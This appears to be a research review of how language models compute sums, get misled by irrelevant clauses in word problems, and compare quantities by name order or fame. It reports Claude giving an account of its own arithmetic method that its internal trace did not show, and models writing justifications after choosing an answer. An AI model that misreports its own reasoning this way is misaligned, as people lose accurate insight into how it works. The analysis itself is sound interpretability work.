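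When asked how it had reached 95, Claude said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers did not find those steps in their trace. The trace could have missed something, because the replacement component only approximates the original layers. But the method found in the trace works without a separate carry, as long as the rough sum is accurate enough to distinguish 95 from 85. This is also consistent with Sutter and colleagues' failure to find a carry that Llama 3.1 8B's addition depended on.

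### Numbers as angles

Other researchers describe the same kind of calculation with trigonometry. In one version, summarised by the research institute IAIFI, a number's hidden state lies on a helix. One part of the state grows steadily with the number, while other parts trace circles with periods such as 2 and 10. When the researchers moved a state to another number's place on the helix, the model's output changed accordingly.

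On a circle with period T, the number n sits at an angle of 360° × n/T. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles and dropping any full turns:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, if the sum is below 100 |

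The circle with period 100 would be enough by itself if the model could read it perfectly. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with period 2, 94 and 96 are on the opposite side from 95.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identified neurons that do this in Llama 3.1 8B. Layer 18 has 28 of them, about 0.2% of its feed-forward neurons, and each responds to numbers with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Switching them off lowered the model's accuracy on sums of two numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other feed-forward neurons in that layer instead lowered it only to 86%. Most of the errors in this second test involved two large operands, so the researchers suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods. Switching off just the two neurons that distinguish odd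 from even numbers shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers.

Feucht and colleagues found these neurons with the help of Distributed Alignment Search, which can wrongly identify unrelated directions as a mechanism. That is unlikely here, because removing the 28 neurons lowered the model's accuracy by 71 points, while removing Sutter and colleagues' supposed carry from the same model hardly affected its accuracy.

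Llama also uses the same neurons for questions such as "what month is six months after August?" It adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only then converts 14 to February, rather than counting around a clock with 12 positions. Inserting the state from this question into an ordinary sum made the model answer 14. Such transfers gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. For months questions that the model had answered wrongly, the state still contained the right sum in 63% of the interventions. In those cases the error was in converting the sum to a month, which an accuracy score would not show.

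### How far the accounts agree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from describing the same mechanism in different terms. For example, one account treats a neuron that responds when the sum leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 5 as a remainder heuristic, while the other treats it as part of a circle with period 5. Claude's path for the last digit gives the same information as a circle with period 10. A rough range for the sum can come from a circle with a long period or from the part of the state that grows steadily.

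The main disagreement is about how the neurons are organised. Nikankin and colleagues describe the heuristics as unrelated and argue that circles capture only part of the mechanism. Feucht and colleagues find that neurons with the same period work together so that their combined output points to the correct angle, which is a systematic way of computing the remainder of a sum. For adding small numbers in Llama, Feucht and colleagues' account seems better supported, because it specifies how the neurons combine and needs so few of them. But it covers one operation and mainly one layer, and it does not obviously explain the division neurons that favour a few unrelated results.

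The circle-based account may not apply to other models either. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma4 12B, which writes its answers one digit at a time, and found a set of 22 directions in its hidden states that control the answer. The 11 directions that best matched the circles produced only 23% of the full set's effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B.

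Gemma4 also seems to work out the whole answer before it writes the first digit. Thirteen of the directions have almost no influence on the digit being written. When the researchers swapped the content of those 13 directions between two numbers with the same first digit, the first digit stayed the same, but the second changed to the other number's in 77.6% of cases. Nikankin and colleagues had warned that their findings might not hold for models that split numbers into single digits, and the Gemma4 results suggest they were right to be cautious.

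### From a story to a sum

In a word problem, the model must also determine which operation to use. Cheng and colleagues traced this in Llama-3 8B with simple problems of one or two steps. Around layers 13 and 14, attention brings the operation to the last token. The operands follow in layers 15 and 16, and the feed-forward part of layer 18 then contributes most to computing the result. Feucht and colleagues found their neurons in the same layer of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B.

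An operation can be transferred from one problem to another without its numbers. In one example, Cheng and colleagues take an internal state from a problem about x − y and insert it into a problem whose answer is 5 + 3 = 8. The model then answers 2, which is 5 − 3. It had apparently represented subtraction in a form that it could apply to whatever operands it was given.

This suggests that a shortcut based on the word "more" would make the model wrongly choose addition in the earlier layers and then add correctly. Cheng and colleagues' patches don't show how the model chooses the operation. In their example, the two problems have the same numbers but different verbs, with "buys" for addition and "eats" for subtraction. A model that chooses the operation from the story's meaning and one that chooses it from the verb alone would both pass. A better test would use the problem about Tom's and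 Ann's apples, which contains "more" but requires subtraction, and check which operation the state favours after layer 14.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether the later-layer neurons that compute the answer are the same for symbols, word problems and Python code. Accuracy depended heavily on the format. The smallest of their three Llama models, with 1 billion parameters, solved 21.0% of multiplications in symbols, 48.2% in word problems and 73.3% in code. Yet many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. In the 8-billion-parameter model, keeping only these shared neurons in the later layers preserved most of the performance on addition and subtraction, while removing them reduced performance far more than removing random neurons did.

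The researchers then took problems that the model had failed when they were written in symbols but solved in another format, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same circuit for both formats and that the failures come from the state of that circuit.

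The repairs are weaker evidence for this than they appear. By that stage, the neurons in the successful run already carry the answer, which is also correct for the failed run because both runs have the same operands. Copying the activations may therefore supply the right answer regardless of what went wrong earlier in the failed run. The experiment does show that the model can use an answer from these neurons in either format.

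The shared neurons' roles also varied more across formats than the term "form-invariant" implies. Only 30.6% of these neurons had exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats, although the types overlapped far more than chance would predict. For addition, 53.9% did.

### Are partial rules shortcuts?

There is a good case that rules about a sum's last digit or range are not spurious correlations. The last digit of a sum always depends only on the last digits of the operands, so a rule that uses them is correct arithmetic, though it determines only part of the answer. The same is true of a range rule with correct limits. If the rules together leave only one number, the model has determined the answer as surely as a child who carries the 1, a method that also depends on a memorised table of one-digit sums.

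A bias towards round numbers, like the one Stolfo and colleagues found in the distilled GPT-2, is different because it favours 50 whatever the operands are. Always answering 0 in a division test is wrong because it also ignores the operands. One way to tell the cases apart is to change the operands and see whether the rule's output changes as arithmetic requires.

However, real neurons only approximate these rules. Some of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues classified did not respond to many problems that their rule should cover. A collection of such neurons can be reliable for common sums and unreliable for others, much like a shortcut. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 does not help with a result of 15,000, whereas school addition works for numbers of any length because it repeats the same step for every column.

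Baeumel and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX-20B adds two numbers well, but its accuracy was at most 12% on problems with three operands, such as 75 + 16 − 48. In 62% of these problems, they could detect no more than one of the three operands reaching the last token. Missing operands are a likely explanation for the failures, but not a certain one, because the decoding method can miss information that the model stores in another form.

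Other models can chain operations to some extent. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, examined expressions such as 3 + (6 − 2), mainly in Qwen2.5 14B. From about layer 31, they could read both the intermediate result, 4, and the final result, 7, from the last token. In one group of expressions, the signal for the first result then faded as the final one became clearer, which suggests that the model was using the intermediate result. Other groups did not follow this pattern. The researchers conclude that the model's method is "neither purely memory-based nor purely reasoning-based".

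Partial rules also make it harder to diagnose an error from the wrong answer. If a model outputs 795 for 1,207 − 512, it could have skipped a borrow, which is the obvious explanation, or it could have computed the last two digits correctly and estimated the size of the result 100 too high, without using borrows at all.

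## Irrelevant clauses in word problems

A bakery sells 40 loaves on Monday, 5 of them slightly smaller than usual, and 30 on Tuesday. How many loaves does it sell? The answer is 70, since the smaller loaves still count, but some language models subtract the 5 and answer 65. The clause about size is a distractor, a statement irrelevant to the answer. A distractor does not change the required calculation, so harder arithmetic cannot explain the wrong answer, as it can when researchers change a problem's numbers.

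### From one added sentence to GSM-NoOp

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built the GSM-IC test by adding a single irrelevant sentence, in many different versions, to 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. With a chain of thought, the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 fell from 95.0% to 72.4%. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the problem's own topic (63.1%) than when it was about something else, such as a person's shoe size (80.7%). The size of the added number mattered much less.

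A distractor can cause an error even if its number never enters the calculation. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, so she spends $48 a year. The distractor was a sentence about a neighbour who buys shampoo every 10 months. With one prompting method, the model used the 10 and answered $960. With an ordinary chain of thought, it repeated the irrelevant sentence and did not use the 10, but it still got the problem wrong, answering $96 as if Maria bought a bar every month.

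Shi and colleagues also report that the model solved at most 18% of the problems under every distractor. This measure is very strict because each problem had about 40 versions. A solver that failed on a random 2% of versions would get all 40 right only 45% of the time. Many of the errors also varied from sample to sample. Taking the most common answer from 20 sampled solutions raised accuracy from 72.4% to 88.1%.

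The better-known test is GSM-NoOp, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added distractors to their GSM-Symbolic templates. In their example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o and from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview. The widely quoted drop of "up to 65%" is in percentage points and refers to Phi-3 Mini, which fell from 83.7% on the GSM8K test set to 18.0%. Eight worked examples of the same question without the distractor did not help the main models tested, although they helped some weaker ones considerably.

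Some of these answers are plainly wrong. In one, o1-preview took 10% off the prices Liam must pay "now" because the problem mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year. A less clear item asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. Mirzadeh and colleagues consider the donation irrelevant, which makes the answer $60. Both o1 models compared the cost of the items left after the donation and answered $39. A person could easily read the question that way, since "if" normally introduces a condition that matters. Apple, where the researchers worked, did not release the dataset, so outsiders cannot count how many items are similarly ambiguous.

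### More distractors and newer models

In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built the GSM-DC benchmark to control the number of distractors precisely. Each problem starts as a graph in which nodes are quantities and arrows show which quantities depend on others. A program picks the path that leads to the answer, adds between 1 and 15 nodes off that path, and turns every link into a sentence, for example that one campus has one more supermarket of some chain than another. Because the program picked the path, it can check every step of a model's solution.

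On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta got every step right in 43% of cases with one distractor and 19% with fifteen. GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. These scores exaggerate how often the models went wrong, because a single faulty or undefined step fails the whole solution, and accuracy on the final answer stayed relatively high. The problems also use unusual arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so 4 × 4 gives 1, and a random guess has a one in five chance of being right. GPT-4.1 scored only 26% even with a single distractor, which suggests that much of its trouble came from the format.

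Yang and colleagues describe the error rate as growing roughly as a power of the number of distractors, with an exponent of 0.49 for Grok at five steps. That exponent cannot describe these step scores, because it would raise an error rate of 57% to more than 200%. The scores still clearly fall as distractors are added in all six models they tested.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by interleaving the text of two competition problems and telling the model to solve only one. Across this and the paper's other rearrangements of the text, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 lost little accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts. Open models lost up to 54% on average. However, the interleaving test doesn't quite measure whether models can notice an irrelevant clause, because the prompt tells them which problem to ignore.

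Longer reasoning doesn't always help a model ignore irrelevant numbers. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models "You have an apple and an orange", inserted up to five irrelevant numerical statements, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with a larger reasoning budget. When the researchers let DeepSeek R1 reason freely and ranked its answers by length, its accuracy with five distractors fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. Changing its reasoning budget made little difference, so confusion may have caused the long answers rather than the reverse. On GSM-IC, longer reasoning did not lower accuracy.

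Smaller reasoning models also remain vulnerable to irrelevant clauses. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that they lost 14.2 to 19.9 points on Bengali word problems with distractors, while writing about five times as many tokens as standard models. Across the models tested, the most harmful distractors gave a quantity that belonged to another person or thing.

### A matched control

Adding "5 of them slightly smaller" to a problem makes it longer, adds a number and suggests a subtraction. Any of these changes could cause an error, and comparing the new problem with the original can't show which one did. Isolating the effect of the suggested subtraction requires a control clause with the same length and number that doesn't suggest subtracting.

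Qu and Gomes built such a control for *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, published in September 2026. To recreate GSM-NoOp, they had Claude Opus 4.7 propose three distractors for each template, chose one, and used a program to fill in the names and numbers. For each distractor, they then wrote a filler clause with the same number in a harmless role, and padded the shorter text with phrases such as "as noted" until the lengths matched. In the bakery problem, the filler might mention that the shop is on bus route 5. A third set replaced the number with a word such as "some".

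The three sets divide the loss of accuracy into parts. The table shows the size of each part, in percentage points, for three models that wrote out their reasoning.

| Model | Extra clause without a number | Adding the number | Hinting at an operation | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 4.2 | 11.9 | 17.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3 | 7.3 | 22.7 | 30.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.5 | 1.6 | 13.5 | 15.6 |

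Extra length barely reduced accuracy, and the hint accounted for more than two thirds of the drop in accuracy in every model. A model that used every number in a problem would have done as badly on the filler problems as on the distractor problems, so these models were apparently responding mainly to the hint in the clause.

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they surrounded a target problem with other complete problems. The five open models they tested, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, tolerated a moderate number of extra math problems. They did worse when the extra problems shared the target's topic but required a different operation.

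### Four stages in Llama 3.3 70B

Qu and Gomes then looked for the point inside the network where the distractor does its damage. They propose that Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, handles a word problem in four stages. For the bakery problem without its distractor, these would be:

1. Schema, complete by layer 22: the bakery and the loaves drop out, leaving two quantities and a request for their total.
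2. Operation plan, complete by layer 36: add the first quantity to the second.
3. Operand binding, at layer 40: the plan becomes 40 + 30.
4. Computation, complete by layer 80: the result is 70.

To find the boundaries, they examined the hidden state just before the answer in problems that the model had solved without written reasoning. At layer 22, a probe for the story's names and objects fell from 0.78 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. A probe for the operands jumped to 0.77 at layer 40, and one for the final answer reached 0.93 at layer 80. No probe marks layer 36, because the same plan can take many equivalent forms and there is no single label to train on.

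The evidence for layer 36 comes from patching experiments by Qu and Gomes. They took pairs of problems that differed by one required operation and replaced the hidden states of the whole question in one with those from the other. On a scale from 0 (no transfer) to 1 (full transfer), the effect was 1.00 before layer 22 but 0.21 at layer 36. For pairs that differed only in their numbers, the effect was 0.62 at layer 39 and fell to 0.26 at layer 40. The model therefore seems to extract the operations from the question earlier than the numbers. The two stages must overlap somewhat, though, because the effect of 0.62 at layer 39 means the model had already extracted some of the information about the numbers before layer 40.

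To locate the failure, they applied the same method to 346 pairs in which Llama solved the filler version but failed the distractor version. They patched the question's hidden states from the filler version into the distractor version one layer at a time, let the model write its reasoning, and measured how much each patch restored the probability of the right answer.

The effect was 1.00 up to layer 22 and fell to 0.10 by layer 36. The high values in the early layers are expected, because replacing the whole question there amounts to asking the other question. By layer 36, the necessary information from the question, including whatever leads to the subtraction, has already moved to the later tokens, so repairing the question no longer helps. The fall occurs in the same layers as for pairs with different operations, and before the drop at layer 40 for pairs with different numbers, which places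 the failure in planning. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 14B showed a fall in the corresponding layers.

### Heads that read the distractor

Attention heads are a plausible source of the errors that an irrelevant clause causes, because they carry information from the clause to later tokens. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Thinking attended much more to distractors when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly. This correlation does not establish that attention causes the errors, since a model that has already started to use a clause will also need to attend to it.

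Qu and Gomes selected heads by what they write from the clause. In each wrong solution, they found the first sentence that used the distractor's number and took its first token as the target. They then scored every head:

head's score = sum over the clause's tokens of (attention to the token × effect of the copied information on the target)

A positive score means that the head, by attending to the clause, makes the model more likely to begin that sentence, and a negative score means that it makes the model less likely to. The study found 163 promoting heads and 134 suppressing heads in layers 23 to 36.

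The target only roughly indicates whether a model uses the distractor. In the kiwi problem, Llama 3 8B's sentence began with "Five", but o1-mini's began with "However", which could introduce almost any statement.

Throughout each solution, the researchers then switched these heads off on problems that Llama normally solved and doubled their output on distractor problems that it had failed. The random heads came from outside layers 23 to 36.

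| Heads | Accuracy on solved problems when off | Share of failures corrected when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 134 suppressing | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 163 promoting | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Both sets | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Random, same number as the suppressing set | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| Random, same number as both sets | 0.98 | not reported |

The model lost almost all of its ability when both sets of heads were switched off. Two annotators, who did not know which heads were off, classified 60 of the resulting failures and agreed that 91% came from wrong or missing operations, compared with 10% when random heads were off. For example, in one problem a fog bank takes 398 minutes to cover 3 miles, and the model has to work out how long it needs to cover 42 miles. Without the selected heads, the model answered 398.

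The comparison with random heads doesn't control for how many heads each layer loses. The two sets contain 297 heads in only 14 layers, an average of 21 per layer and more than a quarter of the heads in those layers. The random heads were spread over 66 layers, so each layer lost only four or five on average. Removing more than a quarter of the heads from neighbouring layers might ruin the model whichever heads they were. Removing random heads from the same 14 layers would test whether it matters which heads are removed.

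Doubling is a more delicate test, but its results don't fit a simple division between heads that suppress the distractor and heads that promote it. Doubling random heads corrected 19% of the failures, presumably because some were so close that any disturbance could change the answer. The suppressing heads' own contribution is therefore closer to 32 points than 51. Doubling the promoting heads corrected 33%, although it should have made matters worse. Qu and Gomes explain that their score covers only a head's direct effect on one token through one clause, while doubling changes everything the head does. That is reasonable, but it also means that the names of the two sets are a poor guide to their overall role. Both sets may help the model work out which operations it needs.

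They also tested doubling only on failures, so it isn't clear how many right answers it would make wrong. Llama solved 78% of the distractor problems. Correcting half of the remaining 22% would add about 11 points, but making one in seven of the right answers wrong would cancel that gain.

The results for the other two models are weaker. In Gemma, the correction rate was 0.37 for the promoting heads, 0.31 for the suppressing heads and 0.22 for random heads. In Qwen, the corresponding rates were 0.24, 0.26 and 0.21. Qu and Gomes regard this as a replication, but even the largest gap, the 0.15 between promoting and random heads in Gemma, is only slightly more than one standard error. Switching off selected heads severely damaged both models. The evidence that the failure occurs in the planning layers is therefore stronger than the evidence about the role of particular heads.

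### Pattern matching or one weak stage

Mirzadeh and colleagues attribute the failures to pattern matching. They suggest that models turn statements into operations without understanding them, because similar statements called for those operations in training. For instance, a model might treat any "discount" as a multiplication. Qu and Gomes answer that the model follows an orderly process and that the distractor corrupts one stage of it.

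These explanations are compatible. Evidence that a plan forms between layers 22 and 36 shows where the model chooses its operations, but not how. The planning stage could contain a rule that links "5 of them smaller" to subtraction. The model would then bind the numbers and calculate correctly, but the answer would still come from a shortcut. The model could use a similar shortcut for the word "more", which the earlier experiments on choosing an operation did not rule out.

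The strong version of the pattern-matching claim does not fit the results, however. A model that always subtracted after such a clause would fail nearly all of these problems, but Llama 3.3 70B solved 78%. The clause seems to add support for a wrong plan, which the model follows when support for the right one is weak. To test this, researchers could patch the state that supposedly holds the subtraction into an unrelated problem and see whether the model subtracts there too. Cheng and colleagues transferred operations this way between simple problems without distractors.

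### A shortcut or a fair reading

School problems seldom include numbers that the solver doesn't need. Shi and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks resemble exams in this respect, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models' training problems contained only necessary information. A solver who knows this convention has good reason to try to use every number. Gema and colleagues noticed that models tried to use everything in the prompt, and acknowledge that this may be desirable. Users usually mention a detail because it matters. Shi and colleagues also cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made children and some adults less accurate.

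The convention justifies the answer of $39 in the donation problem, where the wording suggests that the solver should account for the donated items. It does not justify 65 loaves in the bakery problem, because smaller loaves still count as loaves on any reading of the question. The correlation between a number appearing in a school problem and the solver needing it is spurious, since its presence does not determine whether it is needed. A model that subtracts the 5 because it is there, or because "smaller" suggests subtraction, is using a shortcut, even if the convention explains how it might have learned to do so.

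Most of the errors had some cause other than models following the convention. Shi and colleagues told models that it didn't apply by adding "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" to the prompt. Code-davinci-002's accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.8%, which recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the distractors. If the model had merely been following the convention, the instruction should have recovered most of it.

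Changing the training data had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on GSM-DC problems of up to 15 steps, one without distractors and the other with many. On new problems of that length without distractors, both versions got every step right about 82% of the time. On new problems with distractors, the version trained without them scored 36%, and the version trained with them scored 78%. However, the same program wrote the training and test problems, so the second version may have learned to recognise that program's distractors rather than irrelevance in general.

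## Comparing quantities by order, fame and unit

The question "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" contains no distractor and only requires comparing two numbers. A model that answers it incorrectly either has the wrong lengths or has usable lengths but does not apply them. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by also asking for each length.

### The choice and the numbers behind it

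Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, tested ten open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Their questions covered ten attributes, such as the population of cities, the height of mountains and the hotness of peppers, with up to 1,000 entities for each. Every pair appeared in 12 prompts. Three wordings asked for the larger entity and three for the smaller, each with the names in both orders. The researchers also asked each model directly for every entity's value, using three wordings, and kept the reply in which the model was most confident.

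They used three measures:

- Pairwise accuracy is the share of choices that are correct.
- Numerical accuracy is the share of comparisons that the model's stated values put in the right order.
- Internal consistency is the share of choices that agree with the order of the stated values.

Suppose a model gives 2,500 km for the Danube and 6,000 km for the Nile, then picks the Danube as the longer river. Both lengths are too low, but their order is right, so the pair counts towards numerical accuracy. The choice counts against pairwise accuracy and internal consistency.

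Numerical accuracy was substantially higher than pairwise accuracy, so the models would have done better by comparing their own figures. The smallest models' choices were barely better than chance. Larger models chose better but did not always have more accurate figures. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B beat much bigger models on numerical accuracy.

The real gap is probably somewhat smaller. When a reply contained several numbers, the researchers' program took the one closest to the truth, which raises numerical accuracy. For cities, the direct question asked for the population including the metropolitan area, while the comparison asked only which city had the larger population, so a model could answer both correctly and still count as inconsistent. But city population is only one of the ten attributes, and many answers changed with the order of the names, which has no bearing on the values.

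### Sixteen kinds of comparison

Lehmann and colleagues examined three cues that a model might use instead of the numbers: the order of the names, popularity as measured by page views, and co-occurrence, meaning how closely a name is associated in text with words such as "longest" rather than "shortest".

The correlation between popularity and size is spurious in the strict sense. The more popular entity was larger in 68% of comparisons between countries, 65% between stadiums and 61% between rivers. A model that always chose the more famous country would therefore seem fairly knowledgeable about populations. Among chemical elements, the more popular one had the higher atomic number in only 24% of comparisons, because familiar elements such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen are light.

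To separate the cues from knowledge and from one another, the researchers gave each comparison four yes-or-no labels: whether the larger entity was more popular, whether it came first in the prompt, whether it was more strongly associated with "large" words, and whether the model's own values were in the right order. These labels divide the comparisons into 16 cells. For each prompt wording, the researchers drew as many comparisons from every cell as the smallest cell contained. In the resulting balanced subset, each cue favours the right answer half the time, and knowing one cue does not help to predict another.

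For Qwen3 32B, the balanced subset kept 4,800 of 22,872 city comparisons but only 90 of 4,704 country comparisons. Ninety comparisons cannot be divided equally among 16 cells, so the country part was not fully balanced. The model's own values are also wrong in half of the subset by design, so accuracy there is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary questions.

The size of each effect is a risk ratio, the accuracy when a cue favours the right answer divided by the accuracy when it favours the wrong one. Here is an invented example for order, with the same 1,000 pairs in both rows:

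| Position of the larger entity | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 720 of 1,000 | 72% |
| Second | 360 of 1,000 | 36% |

For at least 360 of the pairs, more than a third, changing the order must have changed whether the answer was right. The risk ratio is 72/36 = 2, but this ratio depends on the starting percentage. A 36-point rise from 60% to 96% gives a ratio of only 1.6, which is why Lehmann and colleagues warn against comparing ratios between models.

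Order was the strongest of the three surface cues in every model, with a ratio of almost 2 for Qwen3 1.7B. The ratios for popularity were about 1.1 to 1.25, and those for co-occurrence were about 1.05 to 1.15. The ratio for the model's own knowledge grew with model size and reached about 1.5 in the largest models. It was lower than the ratio for order in most small and medium-sized models.

Order also affects some much newer models, at least on other tasks. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models which of two versions of a machine-learning study was methodologically sound, and Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the clearest order effects. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which tested models on questions about videos, concludes that position bias "narrows at the frontier but does not disappear". But it found no statistically significant preference for option A in the strongest models, including GPT-5.6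 Sol.

### Order can be set, fame cannot

The evidence is strongest for the effect of order because the experimenters varied the order themselves, swapping the names and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged.

Nobody can make the Danube more famous for the duration of a prompt. Lehmann and colleagues could only select comparisons in which popularity was unrelated to the other three facts, and some fifth factor may still go along with it. They estimated how strong such a factor would have to be with the E-value:

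E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

where RR is the risk ratio. For a ratio of 1.2, E is 1.2 + √0.24 = 1.69. An unmeasured factor could then explain the whole effect if it was associated with both popularity and accuracy by a ratio of about 1.7.

The size of the gap between the two entities' values is a plausible confounder. Because fame and height tend to go together, a mountain that is both taller and more famous than another will usually be taller by a wide margin. When the lower mountain is more famous, the two heights will tend to be closer. Wide gaps make questions easier, so accuracy could be higher where popularity favours the right answer even if the model ignores popularity. The ratio for the model's own knowledge has the same weakness, since rough figures are more likely to be in the right order when the gap is wide. Also matching the comparisons by gap would address both problems.

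The design does rule out the simpler explanation that a model just tends to name famous things. With that tendency, popularity would help the model when the prompt asked for the larger entity and hurt it when the prompt asked for the smaller. Half of the prompts asked for each, so the two effects would largely cancel. A ratio above 1 therefore points to some link between fame and size.

However, researchers can change fame during training. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 163 million parameters on about a billion tokens of ordinary text, mixed with a small share of sentences that compare two countries. Ordinary text mentions some countries far more often than others. The OLMo 2 corpus, for example, mentions China 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. When comparison sentences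 made up 0.1% of the mix, the models' choices first followed how often each country had appeared, then its position in the prompt, and finally its actual area. When the researchers selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the first phase was much weaker and the models learned to compare correctly sooner.

This is causal evidence, but part of the result follows from the design, because when all countries are equally frequent, the model can hardly choose a more frequent one. Making Luxembourg common and China rare would be a stronger test, since a model that relies on frequency should then favour Luxembourg. Selecting different text also changes the topics it covers, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

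They found the same sequence in versions of OLMo 2 saved during training. Three of Lehmann and colleagues' models came from this family. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters kept choosing by position when they compared countries by area. The 13-billion model began to compare correctly after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. At the end of its main training phase, even the largest model still chose by position in some comparisons. When asked which of two universities had more students, it chose whichever came first in 37.2% of pairs. When it compared countries by area, its answer depended on the order in 12.8% of pairs and was right in both orders in 78.1%.

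### Predicting choices from the cues alone

Lehmann and colleagues also tried to predict each model's choices without using the values it stated. They fitted a logistic regression with two inputs: which of the two entities was more popular, and which was more strongly associated with "large" words. Its constant term captured any preference for the first or second name. The regression predicted the smallest models' choices better than their stated values did, but for larger models the stated values predicted better.

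The comparison favors the regression, which could learn from the model's other choices, while the rule "follow the stated values" was fixed. The regression's average accuracy was also modest, between 59% and 70%, and was lowest for the two 1-billion-parameter models, whose choices were largely unpredictable.

The regression can predict a large model's choices well even if the model doesn't use a shortcut. The less popular element has the higher atomic number 76% of the time, so the regression could predict 76% of the choices of a model that never made a mistake. It predicted 75% of Qwen3 32B's choices for elements. For countries, popularity alone would predict 68% of a perfect model's choices, and the regression predicted 70% of Qwen3 32B's.

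Swapping the names gives clearer results here too. The researchers reversed the order in comparisons where the model's choice had agreed with both its values and the regression. Larger models such as OLMo 2 32B and Mistral 24B kept their answer in roughly 80% of these cases. Qwen3 1.7B and OLMo 2 7B often switched to the answer that their position preference predicted.

To find out when a model follows its own numbers, Lehmann and colleagues compared choices that agreed only with the stated values and choices that agreed only with the surface cues. In the 32-billion-parameter models, the gap between the stated values was 0.79 standard deviations larger in the first group, and the values were more accurate. In the 1-billion-parameter models, the gap differed by about 0.04. They conclude that 32B models rely on their numbers selectively, when those numbers are more reliable, and that 7B and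 8B models do not. In their view, this explains how a larger model can choose better than a smaller one that has more accurate figures.

However, a model could produce these results without selecting a strategy, by giving fixed weights to the difference in length and to the order. Suppose the difference between two lengths adds 3 points to the longer river's score, and being mentioned first adds 1 point. The longer river then wins in either order. If the lengths are so close that their difference adds only half a point, whichever river is mentioned first wins. A larger model may simply give more weight to the numbers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern in models that judge other models' answers, where position matters most when the candidates are close in quality.

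Written reasoning reduced the influence of the cues. When the three Qwen3 models could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before answering, pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points and internal consistency by nearly as much. The effects of order, popularity and co-occurrence became negligible in the 8B and 32B versions, but order still had a strong effect in the 1.7B version.

Internal consistency remained well below 100%, partly because the models did not always give the same values. When asked directly for the heights, Qwen3 32B gave 2,160 metres for Mount Davis and 1,686 for Grand Colombier. When it reasoned about which was lower, it wrote 1,482 and 1,547 metres and correctly chose Mount Davis. That choice agrees with the numbers in its reasoning but counts as inconsistent, because the measure uses the heights it gave when asked directly. In other written solutions, the models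 seemed to choose an answer first and then add numbers to justify it.

### 110 centimetres or 1.2 metres

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two measurements of length or mass was larger. The prompt supplied the numbers, so the models needed no knowledge of rivers or mountains. The study tested Qwen3 and Olmo 3 base models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and two instruction-tuned Qwen3 models.

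They describe each comparison by its margin, using base-10 logarithms:

margin = (log first numeral − log second numeral) + (log first unit − log second unit)

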